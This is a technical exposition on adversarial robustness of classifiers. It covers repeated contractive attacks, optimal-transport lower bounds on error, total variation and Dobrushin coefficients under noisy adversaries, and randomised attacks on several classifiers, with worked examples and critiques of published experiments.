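| Calls | Class distance | Distance each input has moved | Loss of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
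| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.404 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.439 | 0.579 |
| 26 | 0.065 | 0.468 | 0.631 |

An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can make one call, which raises the loss to 0.153. No adversary with that budget can raise it further in this example. The positives stay at 0.45 or above and the negatives at −0.45 or below, so the classifier h(x) = 4x still has a loss of at most 0.153.

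Aiming for a larger class distance saves many calls but reduces the movement only a little. Going from a distance of 0.04 to 0.004 takes 22 more calls at η = 0.1 but moves each input only another 0.018. Most of the movement happens early, with half of it in the first seven calls.

### How the movement adds up over repeated calls

A contraction also limits the movement from above. As in the proof of Banach's theorem, each call moves an input at most 1 − η times as far as the previous call did. If the first call moves no input further than m, then after J calls every input is within

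m · (1 − (1 − η)^J) / η

of where it started. With η = 0.1 and J = 26, the factor multiplying m is 9.35, which is exactly what happens in the table, where a first move of 0.05 grows to 0.468. The factor never exceeds 1/η. But for a very weak adversary 1/η is large, so at η = 0.01 an unnoticeable first step can grow up to a hundredfold.

A builder might hope to avoid this by starting from an adversary with tiny steps. Let α be the budget for a single call, and suppose the contraction has a fixed point x* and the data reach a distance R from it. The farthest input moves at most α in one call and ends up at most (1 − η)R from x*. The triangle inequality then gives

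R ≤ α + (1 − η)R, and so η ≤ α/R

An adversary that never moves an input by more than 1% of R therefore has a contraction rate of at most 0.01. Theorem 12 then guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the class distance only after at least 459 calls. Smaller steps require more calls but don't reduce the total distance the data must move.

The same inequality applies to the whole chain, because J repetitions of a contraction are also a contraction, with the same fixed point and rate 1 − (1 − η)^J. If α is now the budget for the finished attack, this rate is at most α/R, and the class distance that the theorem guarantees is at least (1 − α/R)W. If an attacker can move inputs by at most a tenth of R, the theorem can't guarantee a class distance below 90% of the original. The real distance may fall faster than the guaranteed one, as it did with the Gaussian kernel, but it can't fall by more than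 2α if the distance and α are measured in the same space.

A version of the argument without a fixed point uses two inputs a distance D apart. Each moves at most α in one call, so η ≤ 2α/D. Suppose the inputs are all possible greyscale pictures, distance is the root-mean-square difference between pixels, and one call may change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. An all-black picture and an all-white one are 255 apart, so η is at most 0.063. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction then takes at least 72 calls. By the end, the black and white pictures are less than 3 levels apart, so at least one has moved by 126 levels or more.

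Contractions also waste movement, because they bring all inputs together and not only inputs of opposite classes. Let S be the average distance between two inputs drawn at random from the data. Averaging the triangle inequality over such pairs shows that J calls, each with rate η, move the data on average by at least

½ · (1 − (1 − η)^J) · S

For example, suppose the positives are spread evenly along a line from (−1, 0.1) to (1, 0.1) and the negatives along a line from (−1, −0.1) to (1, −0.1), so the class distance is only 0.2. An adversary that sets the second coordinate to zero merges the classes perfectly and moves every input by 0.1. This map isn't a contraction, because it leaves any two positives as far apart as before. Any contraction that guarantees a 99% reduction must also shorten the lines, which moves the inputs by at least 0.33 on average. Mixing towards the origin moves them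 by about 0.51. The boosted attack can therefore be large even when the classes are close, if the data within each class are spread out.

### When the learner relies on faint features

So far we have measured movement in feature space, but a person looking at a picture notices changes in its pixels. Suppose the distance between two inputs' features is at most K times the distance between the inputs. An average move of (W − δ)/2 in feature space then requires an average move of at least (W − δ)/(2K) in the input. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, K is 1/σ, so the bound is σ(W − δ)/2.

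When K is large, this bound is small, and the attack may move the data only slightly. Suppose the learner's feature map is Φ(x) = 100x₁, where x₁ is the first coordinate of the input. The positives have x₁ = 0.005 and the negatives have x₁ = −0.005, so the classes are 1 apart in feature space. The weak adversary multiplies x₁ by 0.9 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Because Φ depends only on x₁, this shrinks feature-space distances by 10%. After 26 calls, the classes are less than 0.069 apart in feature space, and no input has moved by more than 0.005.

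So repetition can produce an attack that is strong and hard to see, provided the learner depends on a faint feature. The example also relies on the learner using only that feature. If the kernel also used the other coordinates, the map would leave some pairs of inputs as far apart as before and would no longer satisfy Theorem 12.

Except in such cases, the theorem doesn't turn weak imperceptible perturbations into strong imperceptible ones. If the learner can be defeated only by bringing the inputs themselves close together, and the classes start much more than 2α apart, no chain of calls with a total budget of α can defeat it. An attacker with a fixed budget would have to combine weak attacks other than by composing them, for example by choosing among them at random.

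### The lowest error under a fixed budget

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from the budget instead and calculate exactly how much harm it allows when two classes are equally common. Their adversary sees the label and may move each input independently by up to α. They measure harm by counting errors rather than with a proper loss, and the learner may use any classifier.

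If a positive and a negative lie within 2α of each other, the adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. A classifier gives that point a single label, so it gets at most one of the two inputs right. The adversary therefore wants to match as much of the positive class as possible with negatives within reach. Let T be the smallest share of the matched mass that any transport plan leaves more than 2α apart. Then

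lowest possible error = ½ · (1 − T)

This T is also an optimal transport cost, but it assigns 1 to a pair out of reach and 0 to a pair within reach, whereas W assigns the distance. For finite datasets, Bhagoji and colleagues note that the result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical theorem about matchings in graphs. If the learner can use only some classifiers, the formula is a lower bound on its error.

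A NeurIPS review of *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) pointed out that a condition in the submitted proof forced the data to be discrete. The reviewer added that the lower bound holds without this condition, and the later version of the theorem drops it.

The difference between T and W matters when some pairs are close and others are not. For example, if the positives are at 0 and 4 and the negatives are at 1 and 9, with equal shares, W is 3, because the plan with the least movement takes 0 to 1 and 4 to 9. A budget of 0.5 is far too small to merge the classes, but it lets an attacker move 0 and 1 to the same point. T is then 1/2, and every classifier makes at least 25% errors. A small budget can therefore raise the error rate substantially even when the class distance is large, though it can't reduce the learner to chance.

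Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, connects the two quantities. If matched pairs are W apart on average, Markov's inequality implies that at most a share W/(2α) of them are more than 2α apart. Hence

lowest possible error ≥ ½ · (1 − W/(2α))

Dohmatob writes ε for the distance 2α between matched inputs, and in the corresponding attack each input moves by at most ε/2. He also gives a more general version for Wasserstein distances of any order, which Pydi and Jog obtained independently. The bound is positive only when α exceeds W/2, which is also the threshold at which the triangle inequality first allows a complete merger. With W = 1, a budget of 1 forces at least 25% errors and a budget of 2 at least 37.5%. For budgets up to W/2, the adversary may still be able to force errors, as the earlier example with 25% errors showed.

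Bhagoji and colleagues prove that when two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and opposite means, the adversary's optimal attack is to shift each class as a block towards the other. In one dimension, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest possible error is 2.3% without an adversary, 16% with a budget of 0.5 and 50% with a budget of 1, because the two distributions then coincide. The shift preserves every distance within a class, so it isn't a contraction and moves no input further than it has to. Unlike with a repeated contraction, the adversary must know each input's label, since positives and negatives move in opposite directions.

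In higher dimensions, the choice of distance also matters. If the budget limits the change to each coordinate separately, and the noise is independent with the same variance in every coordinate, the adversary can erase the difference between the two class means in every coordinate where they are within 2α of each other. Faint features like these made a small boosted attack possible above. The adversary can only shrink larger differences. The best classifier therefore changes with the budget, and Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean data and robustness conflict in this setting.

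They also calculated the limit for real images, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. The classes were the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the classes numbered 3 and 7 in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. They computed all distances between images of opposite classes, marked the pairs more than 2α apart and solved the matching problem. They then compared the result with neural networks they had trained against an iterative attack with a Euclidean budget.

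The networks made more errors than the limit required, and the gap grew with the budget. Training no longer converged beyond budgets of about 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The adversary needed a much larger budget to reduce every classifier to chance on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. When the budget instead capped the change to each pixel, the classes were so well separated that Bhagoji and colleagues found the limits less interesting and moved them to an appendix. Trained networks often fail at such budgets, even though the geometry of the data alone does not force a classifier to fail.

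These limits depend on the sample, and on average they understate the unavoidable error. Two finite sets of images have gaps that the full distributions would fill, so matching the samples within 2α is harder. According to Dohmatob, the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, which he calls "No Free lunch for the attacker".

The theorem of Cranko and colleagues assumes more about the learner and less about the adversary than the work above. Bhagoji and colleagues let the learner separate two classes that come arbitrarily close without overlapping, so the adversary has to make inputs from the two classes coincide. A classifier with a limited slope fails once the classes are close. When the classes start 1 apart and L = 4, the slope limit lets the adversary leave a gap of 0.069, which reduces the movement needed by only 0.035 per input.

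### The two experiments of 2019

The two toy experiments of Cranko and colleagues show how harm grows as the data move further, but they don't test Theorem 12, because neither applies a black-box adversary repeatedly.

In the one-dimensional experiment, the adversary mixes each input with the overall mean. The two classes follow bell curves centred at 0.2 and 0.6, with standard deviations of about 0.07 for the positives and 0.14 for the negatives. The learner fits a logistic regression, a linear score trained with the log loss.

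To reduce W from about 0.4 to 0.04, an adversary has to shift at least one class by 0.18 on average. When the classes are equally common, the mixing adversary achieves this reduction by keeping a tenth of each input's distance from the mean, which moves the positives by 0.18 and the negatives by 0.19 on average. Mixing wastes very little movement here because there is only one direction to move in. But the change is not slight, since 0.18 is about two and a half times the standard deviation of the positives.

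In the experiment with 100 ones and 100 threes from the USPS collection of handwritten digits, the budget α limits the sum of the absolute changes to an image's pixels. Cranko and colleagues express α as a fraction of d, the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the average one and the average three. Within this budget, their adversary searches for changes that minimise the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the classes, which, unlike W, averages the squares of distances rather than the distances themselves. The learner is again a logistic regression.

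The table gives its log loss. In labels such as c/a, the first letter denotes the training data and the second the test data, with c for clean digits and a for adversarially altered ones. The second column is not in the paper but follows from the triangle inequality. Each class average can move by at most α, so the two averages stay at least d − 2α apart.

| Strength α/d | Least distance left between class averages | c/c | c/a | a/c | a/a |
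|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.7d | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.4d | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.1d | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

When a learner trains on the altered digits and is tested on more of them, the loss is small at the two lower strengths and then climbs steeply. This fits the second column, since below a strength of 0.5 the adversary can't even make the two class averages match, and a linear classifier can use the remaining difference.

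The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, so anyone who uses these figures should check it. The blunt predictor's log loss is 0.693 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2. Elsewhere in the paper, Cranko and colleagues set this value to 1 for the logistic loss, which suggests base 2. If so, the loss of 0.96 at the highest strength is 4% below the blunt predictor's. With natural logarithms, it would be 39% above, and the learner would have had a lower loss if it had ignored the digits.

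At the two highest strengths, a learner trained on altered digits does worse on altered digits than one trained on clean digits, with losses of 0.55 against 0.48 and 0.96 against 0.74. This should be impossible for a fully fitted, unpenalised logistic regression tested on the same altered digits it had trained on, because fitting minimises the loss on those digits. Overfitting could produce the result if the test set was separate, as could a penalty on the weights. Cranko and colleagues don't explain it. In their one-dimensional experiment, they found the opposite order, and the learner that trained on clean data and faced altered data always had the worst loss.

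The paper reports that training on mildly altered digits lowered the loss on clean digits from 0.03 to 0.00. The loss was still only 0.01 at a strength of 0.45, but rose to 0.20 at 0.60. The paper interprets this as a sign that a weak adversary can improve generalisation, in line with earlier findings. However, the evidence is thin. An average loss of 0.03 over 200 test digits is a total of 6, and with base-2 logarithms, a single digit can contribute that much if the classifier gives its true class a probability of 1/64. The paper reports no error bars or results for other pairs of digits.

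Dohmatob recommends, on theoretical grounds, having the adversary alter the data before training begins, as Cranko and colleagues did. His formulas express the adversary's best attack as a change to the two classes, and he takes this to suggest ordinary training on altered data instead of the usual min-max training. The USPS results support that advice only at low strengths, where training on altered digits reduced the loss on altered digits from 0.11 to 0.02 and from 0.25 to 0.12.

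The altered digits also look clearly different from the originals. Cranko and colleagues describe digits of one class changing smoothly into credible digits of the other. The label stays the same, so a one that now looks like a three still counts as a one. At a strength of 0.60, a high loss is weak evidence that the classifier is fragile, because a person might misread the digit too.

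## Learners that can undo the collapse

The bound on the log loss relies on a limit on the classifier's slope. Without one, a learner that trains on the altered inputs can magnify the small differences that remain between the classes, and often undo the adversary's work completely. To defeat every learner, an adversary has to destroy information, either by making different inputs identical or by adding randomness.

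### Reversing a contraction with large weights

Suppose each call mixes the inputs towards x* and keeps a share 1 − η of every difference. After J calls, an input x has become z = (1 − η)^J · x + (1 − (1 − η)^J) · x*. If a linear learner would have given the original input the score wx + b, it can give z the same score with

h(z) = r·w·z + b − (r − 1)·w·x*, where r = (1 − η)^(−J)

The weight grows by the factor r, and the constant term changes to compensate for x*. For η = 0.1 and J = 26, r is about 15. In the earlier chain, 26 calls raise the log loss from 0.127 to 0.631 for a learner limited to a slope of 4. A slope of 62 brings the loss back to 0.127.

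The learner doesn't need to know η, J or x* to undo the collapse. Every linear rule on the original inputs has a counterpart with the same loss on the altered ones, so ordinary fitting without a penalty on the weights reaches the same lowest loss as on the originals. In their one-dimensional experiment, Cranko and colleagues plot the norm of the fitted weights. They let the learner use any linear function with a constant term and expect its loss to approach the blunt predictor's as the mixing becomes complete. But with unlimited weights, the lowest loss on altered data would stay the same until every input coincided, so it can rise gradually only if the weights are limited or penalized.

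With other features, the weights may have to grow faster. If every input is halved ten times, a learner with the features (1, x, x²) must multiply its weight on x by 1,024 and its weight on x² by about a million to keep its old scores. A learner with a Gaussian kernel may be unable to reproduce its old scores exactly, but on a bounded range of inputs it can approximate them arbitrarily closely if its weights can be large enough.

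Whether the adversary wins therefore depends on which is fixed first, the limit on the learner's Lipschitz constant L or the adversary's number of calls. If the limit is fixed first, the adversary can win by making enough calls, and each doubling of the limit requires only about 0.69/η more. If the number of calls is fixed first, the learner can then choose a limit high enough to undo the contraction, provided the contraction is reversible.

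Undoing the collapse makes the learner fragile. After 26 calls the positives are at 0.032, so shifting them another 0.032 towards the negatives reduces their score to zero. Before the first call, this would have taken a shift of 0.5.

Cranko and colleagues point out that a low limit on the slope doesn't always favour the adversary either. Moving an input by at most α changes its log loss by at most Lα. If the loss on clean data is 0.1, L is 0.5 and α is 0.5, the adversarial loss is at most 0.35, about half the blunt predictor's. However, a learner can combine a low clean loss with a low slope only if the classes start far apart, since its clean loss is at least ln 2 − LW/4. In this example, W must be at least 4.7. The bound also protects only against adversaries with a small perturbation budget, and Theorem 12 doesn't require the budget to be small.

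### Why the best possible error stays the same

A map is reversible if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Any classifier for the original inputs then has an equally good counterpart for the outputs, which reverses the map and then applies the original classifier. The lowest error that any classifier can achieve therefore stays the same, regardless of the number of calls.

In the earlier example, two equally common Gaussian classes have means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying every input by 0.9 twenty-six times reduces the distance between the means from 2 to 0.13. It also shrinks the standard deviation of each class by the same factor, so the lowest possible error stays at 2.3%.

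Total variation measures this kind of separation. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two classes give to any one set of inputs, and it ranges from 0 for identical classes to 1 for classes that never overlap. If a classifier labels the inputs in a set E as positive and the classes are equally common, its error is ½(1 − P(E)) + ½N(E). Choosing the best set gives

lowest possible error = ½ · (1 − total variation)

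By the data-processing inequality, processing the inputs can't increase total variation. A reversible map can't decrease it either, because the inequality also applies to the map's inverse. In the Gaussian example, total variation stays at 0.954 under such a map.

Some contractions aren't reversible. For example, the map |x|/2 sends both −1 and 1 to 1/2, so if the two classes are at −1 and 1, one call defeats every learner.

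Finite precision can also make a reversible contraction irreversible. Suppose pixels have whole-number levels from 0 to 255 and each call moves a pixel 10% of the way towards mid-grey (128). If the adversary makes 26 calls in exact arithmetic and rounds once at the end, only 17 of the 256 levels remain in use. A learner with large weights can still separate black from white, but not two greys that have rounded to the same level. After 53 calls every pixel rounds to 128, and no learner can recover anything.

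If the adversary instead rounds after every call, the contraction stalls, as in the earlier mid-grey example. A learner with large weights can then still tell a black picture from a white one.

### The limit set by class proportions

Even if an adversary makes all inputs identical, a learner that is allowed to make constant predictions can still predict the base rate. In the earlier example with 90% positives, always predicting a probability of 0.9 gives a log loss of 0.325, compared with 0.693 for the blunt predictor, so ε can't fall below 1 − 0.325/0.693, or about 0.53.

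| Share of the larger class | Loss of the best constant prediction | Smallest possible ε |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.92 |

Some learners can't make the constant prediction they need. A prediction of 0.9 requires a score of ln 9, or about 2.2. A learner with a Gaussian kernel and a weight vector of length at most 1 can't give any input a score above 1, so its loss on identical inputs is at least 0.413 and the smallest possible ε is 0.40. If the adversary collapses every input to the origin, a linear learner without a constant term always gives a score of 0, so its loss is 0.693 whatever the proportions.

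Cranko and colleagues remark that for a loss that treats the two classes symmetrically, guaranteeing ε-defeat at one class proportion would guarantee it at all of them. This seems to assume that the adversary achieves the same bound on ‖π·m_P − (1 − π)·m_N‖ at every share π of positives, where m_P and m_N are the classes' average features. Merging the classes doesn't keep the bound the same. If every input has the same feature vector, of length 1, the expression equals |2π − 1|, which is 0 for balanced classes and 0.8 when 90% of inputs are positive.

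When classes are unequal in size, the best constant prediction may be a better standard than the blunt one. By that standard, an adversary that makes all inputs identical succeeds completely, whatever the class proportions.

### Randomised adversaries

So far each input has had one fixed output. A randomised adversary draws the output from a probability distribution that depends on the input. Such a rule is called a Markov kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a kernel classifier). A fixed map is the special case in which each distribution assigns probability 1 to a single output.

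Randomness can reduce total variation, and this harms every learner. Suppose the classes are equally common and the total variation between them, after the adversary has acted, is t. The two distributions then share a part of mass 1 − t. An example from the shared part is equally likely to be positive or negative, so even a learner that knew which examples came from it would have an average loss there of at least ℓ°, the blunt predictor's loss. If the loss is never negative, then

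adversarial loss ≥ (1 − t) · ℓ°

A total variation of at most ε therefore ε-defeats every learner, with no limit on its weights and for any non-negative proper loss.

Dobrushin's coefficient κ measures how much one call reduces total variation. It is the largest total variation between the output distributions of any two inputs. In *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey this and related coefficients, and credit Dobrushin with showing in 1956 that comparing single inputs is enough to compute it.

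The proof resembles that of Theorem 12. Let t be the total variation between the classes before a call. Split each class into the shared part, of mass 1 − t, and a remainder of mass t. The adversary treats the shared parts alike, so they stay shared. Now match the two remainders in any way. The output distributions of each matched pair differ by at most κ, so those of the remainders, averaged over the pairs, also differ by at most κ. After the call, total variation is at most κt. Repeating the argument J times gives

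total variation after J calls ≤ κ^J · (total variation before the first call)

A fixed map gains nothing from this. Its coefficient is 0 if it sends every input to the same output and 1 otherwise.

Suppose every positive input is the bit 1, every negative input is the bit 0, and each call flips each bit independently with probability 10%. The output distributions of 0 and 1 are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so κ = 0.8.

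| Calls | Total variation | Lowest possible error | Lowest possible log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 33.6% | 0.638 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 44.6% | 0.687 |
| 21 | 0.009 | 49.5% | 0.693 |

Twenty-one calls bring total variation below 0.01, which defeats every learner when the classes are equally common. This follows from a standard result in information theory. The 2019 paper does not prove it, and its adversaries are fixed maps.

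For the log loss, fewer calls are enough. With balanced classes, the gap between ln 2 and the lowest possible log loss equals the mutual information between the label and the output, which measures how much the output reveals about the label. According to Polyanskiy and Wu, each call with 10% flips multiplies the mutual information by at most 0.64, the square of 0.8. Eleven calls therefore guarantee that the lowest possible log loss is within 1% of the blunt predictor's.

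The adversary has to draw new randomness for each input. If it tosses one coin to decide whether to flip every bit in the dataset or none, the map is reversible, and a learner that trains on the result loses nothing.

Redundant inputs make the one-call coefficient misleading. Suppose each input has 64 black or white pixels, and each call flips every pixel independently with probability 10%. After one call, a majority vote still almost always distinguishes an all-black picture from an all-white one, so the coefficient is very close to 1, and κ^J falls to 0.01 only after about 6 · 10¹⁵ calls. But 29 calls bring total variation below 0.01 for any two classes of such pictures, because by then each pixel is almost equally likely to be black or white. The builder should therefore calculate the coefficient of the whole chain where possible, instead of raising the one-call coefficient to a power.

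### Adding noise after a contraction

A small amount of noise can make a contraction irreversible. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, bound the total variation between two distributions after the addition of the same noise to both. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the bound is

total variation ≤ W / (s · √(2π))

where W is here the distance between the classes in input space just before the noise.

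In the chain with η = 0.1, 26 calls reduce W from 1 to 0.065. Adding noise with s = 0.1 then limits total variation to at most 0.26, or at most 0.01 after 57 calls. Large weights no longer help the learner, because they magnify the noise as much as the difference between the classes. The adversary has to add the noise after the contraction, since a learner could undo a contraction applied after the noise.

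### When Dobrushin's coefficient is 1

If inputs can lie anywhere on the number line, Gaussian noise has a coefficient of 1, because two inputs that are far enough apart have output distributions that barely overlap. The bound κ^J is then also 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Restricting the inputs to a bounded range solves the problem. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1, and each call adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 and clips the result to that range. Two inputs are at most 1 apart, so κ is at most 0.683, and 13 calls reduce total variation to below 0.01.

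Limiting the average squared size of the inputs is not enough to bring the coefficient below 1. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of two classes whose inputs are all zero except for a small share t, which equals a in one class and −a in the other. With t = 1% and a = 3, the average squared size is only 0.09, yet noise with standard deviation 1 removes just 0.3% of the total variation between the classes, because the few nonzero inputs are too far apart for the noise to hide which class they came from.

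Polyanskiy and Wu therefore replace the coefficient with a function they call the Dobrushin curve. For each t, it gives the largest total variation that can remain after a call if the total variation before it was at most t and the inputs satisfied the limit. For noise Z on the number line whose density is symmetric and falls away from zero, with the average squared size limited to p, the curve is

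F(t) = t · Pr( |Z| ≤ √(p/t) )

The share of total variation that remains is the probability that the noise is no larger than √(p/t). As t falls, this threshold rises, so each call removes a smaller share than the last. Applying F repeatedly with p = 1 gives the following guarantees for Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy noise, each with a scale of 1. Laplace and Cauchy noise take large values more often than Gaussian noise.

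| Noise | Share removed at t = 0.1 | Calls to reach 0.1 | Calls to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.16% | about 150 | about 10²¹ |
| Laplace | 4.2% | 16 | about 5,000 |
| Cauchy | 19.5% | 6 | 26 |

Noise that is occasionally very large works far better because it can hide even rare, extreme inputs. If the noise has a limited range, inputs that are far enough apart remain perfectly distinguishable, and the curve gives no reduction for small t.

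These counts assume that some step between calls brings the inputs back within the limit, because the noise makes them larger. The guarantee has to hold even for the step that preserves the most information. For Gaussian noise, Polyanskiy and Wu prove that total variation falls at least as fast as a constant divided by log J, and that well-chosen steps can keep it from falling faster.

A builder who controls the steps can do much better. Suppose each call multiplies the input by 0.9 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The coefficient over the whole number line is still 1, but the total variation between two classes that start at 0 and 1 is below 0.01 after 49 calls.

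### More than two classes

Dobrushin's coefficient compares inputs in pairs. With three or more classes, every pair may share a possible output even though no output is possible for all of them. Suppose the inputs are the letters A, B and C, and each call replaces a letter with one of the other two at random. The output distributions of any two letters are at total variation distance 1/2, but no output can come from all three letters, because no letter produces itself.

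The Doeblin coefficient τ is the largest probability with which the adversary can be described as ignoring its input and drawing the output from one fixed distribution. In the example, τ is 0 after one call. After two calls, each letter returns to itself with probability 1/2 and becomes each of the others with probability 1/4. Every output therefore has a probability of at least 1/4 whatever the input, and τ is 3 · 1/4 = 3/4. With three equally common classes, one for each letter, a learner can do no better than guess in at least three quarters of cases, so its error is at least 3/4 · 2/3, or 50%.

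The complement, 1 − τ, serves as κ. It equals total variation when there are only two inputs. After J calls it is at most (1 − τ)^J, where τ is the one-call coefficient. As the letters show, this bound may give no guarantee even when repetition works.

*Doeblin Curves* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends Dobrushin's curve in the same way. For any number of input distributions, the new curve gives the largest value of 1 − τ that can remain after a call, given its value before the call and a limit on the inputs. Applying the curve repeatedly bounds the effect of several calls, as long as the inputs meet the limit each time.

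On the number line, Lee and colleagues get the same formulas for Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy noise as in the two-class case, but their limit is stricter. They match inputs across all the distributions so that the inputs coincide as often as possible, take the largest squared size in each matched group, and limit the average of these values.

Without a limit on the inputs, the curve is the straight line (1 − τ)t, which gives no more information than the coefficient. Lee and colleagues also sampled a million random collections of inputs for a kernel with five inputs and five outputs, and found noticeably more contraction than in the curve's worst case. They apply the curves to noisy training algorithms, circuits with noisy gates and differential privacy, but not to adversaries that alter a classifier's inputs.

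## Other ways of turning weak into strong

Repeating a contraction defeats kernel classifiers with limited weights, but it may have to move the data a long way. Other constructions build a strong attack from weak parts without merging the two classes, but they have different requirements, such as full knowledge of the classifiers, the true label of any input, or a substitute network for developing the attack. Another construction strengthens the learner instead, and its call count has nearly the same form as the one in Theorem 12.

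### Choosing at random among attacks

A small change to an image may fool one classifier and leave another unaffected. If the learner can choose among several classifiers, an attacker who always makes the same change may achieve nothing. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) therefore lets the attacker pick the change at random. The attacker knows all n classifiers in full, can change the image by at most α, and tries to maximise the error rate of whichever classifier does best.

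Suppose there are three classifiers. For each pair, some allowed change fools both, but no change fools all three. An attacker who always uses the same change fails against at least one classifier, but one who picks uniformly at random among the three changes, one for each pair, fools each classifier two-thirds of the time. No attacker can guarantee more, because a learner who picks a classifier uniformly at random is right at least a third of the time. The value of the game between attacker and learner is therefore an error rate of 2/3.

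Perdomo and Singer find such a mixture with multiplicative weights, a standard method for solving two-player games. The attacker starts by giving every classifier the same weight. In each round, a procedure called a best-response oracle returns the allowed change that fools classifiers with the largest total weight. The attacker then multiplies the weight of each fooled classifier by 1 − b, where b is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. After T rounds, the attacker uses one of the T changes, drawn at random.

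In the example with b = 1/2, the first change might fool A and B, which leaves C with half the total weight. The second change must then fool C, and might also fool A. B and C are now the heaviest, and the third change fools both. After three rounds, each change has come up once and the weights are equal again.

The proof uses a general inequality for this method. The average error under the running weights is at most the average error of any one classifier, plus b + ln n/(bT). The oracle keeps the left side at or above the game's value in every round. Let δ be the shortfall from that value that the attacker will accept. With b = δ/2 and

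T = 4 ln n / δ²

rounds, rounded up, the two extra terms are at most δ/2 each, so the mixture fools every classifier at a rate within δ of the value. Five classifiers and δ = 0.1 take 644 rounds, and a thousand classifiers take 2,764. Reducing δ to 0.01 multiplies either number by 100.

This is close to AdaBoost, with classifiers in place of training examples and changes in place of weak classifiers. But AdaBoost takes a vote, which can get every example right even if each weak classifier is right on only two thirds of the weight. An attacker can submit only one altered image at a time, so an oracle that fools two thirds of the weight yields a mixture that fools each classifier two thirds of the time. The loop extends the oracle's average success rate to every classifier, but doesn't raise it.

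The mixture's main advantage over repetition is that it stays within the perturbation budget, because every change in it does. However, the oracle is not weak in the earlier sense, since it must find the strongest single attack on any weighted set of classifiers, which requires their parameters. An attacker with only a finite list of ready-made changes could run the same loop with black-box access to the classifiers, by testing each change on each classifier once and looking up the best one in every round. This would produce the best mixture of the changes on the list. In either case, the guarantee covers only the n given classifiers, not a new one that a learner trains on the altered images.

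### What the oracle costs

For linear classifiers, Perdomo and Singer build an exact oracle. With k classes, n classifiers divide the input space into at most kⁿ convex regions, within which each classifier's prediction is constant. The oracle finds the smallest perturbation that moves the input into each region, then chooses the most harmful region reachable within the budget. With three classes, the maximum number of regions grows from 243 for five classifiers to about 3.5 billion for twenty.

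Perdomo and Singer also argue that the problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension, but their theorem covers a slightly different problem: finding a change that makes the weighted error exactly equal to a given number. The proof encodes the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. An oracle only has to find the largest error, which is easy in their construction because each classifier depends only on its own coordinate, so an attacker can fool them all by nudging every coordinate the same way. Their conclusion still seems right, because finding a point that satisfies as many of a list of linear inequalities as possible is known to be NP-hard.

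One substitute for the exact oracle is gradient descent on a weighted sum of losses, where each loss is the margin by which a classifier is still right. The descent provably gets close to the best response if a single allowed change fools every classifier. In that case, however, the adversary can always use that change and gains nothing by randomising.

The experiments use five linear classifiers for the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, each trained with a random 75% of the pixels blanked out, and five ready-made neural networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each dataset, Perdomo and Singer attacked 100 images that all five classifiers had labelled correctly. The table gives the highest accuracy among the five classifiers after the attack and their average accuracy. The oracle is exact for the digits and approximate for ImageNet.

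| Attack | MNIST, best | MNIST, average | ImageNet, best | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack on one classifier | 100% | 80% | 99% | 70.2% |
| Attack on the five combined | 55% | 31.4% | 55% | 26.2% |
| One call to the oracle | 30% | 12% | 36% | 16.2% |
| Loop of 30 rounds | 16.8% | 13.4% | 24.2% | 15.1% |

On the digits, the loop nearly halves the best classifier's accuracy but raises average accuracy slightly, from 12% to 13.4%. The average rises because the mixture also targets the classifier that a fixed change would miss. A fixed change from the exact oracle needed a budget about 20% larger to do as well as the mixture.

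For five classifiers, the theorem guarantees only δ = 0.46 after thirty rounds, so it explains little of this success. The oracle's quality mattered more. With the approximate oracle, the best digit classifier still had 52% accuracy after the loop, a worse result for the attacker than a single call to the exact oracle.

### From a few errors to an error near almost every input

An attacker can also start from the errors that a classifier already makes. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of inputs, an attacker that changes nothing is a weak adversary that succeeds 2% of the time. It becomes a strong one if it can move most other inputs into the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, by changing only a few coordinates.

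For inputs with many independent coordinates, the answer is yes, because of a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Suppose an input has n coordinates, drawn independently of one another (a product distribution), and that the error region has probability ε. Then all but a share δ of inputs are within a constant times

√( n · ln(1/(εδ)) )

changed coordinates of the error region, whatever its shape.

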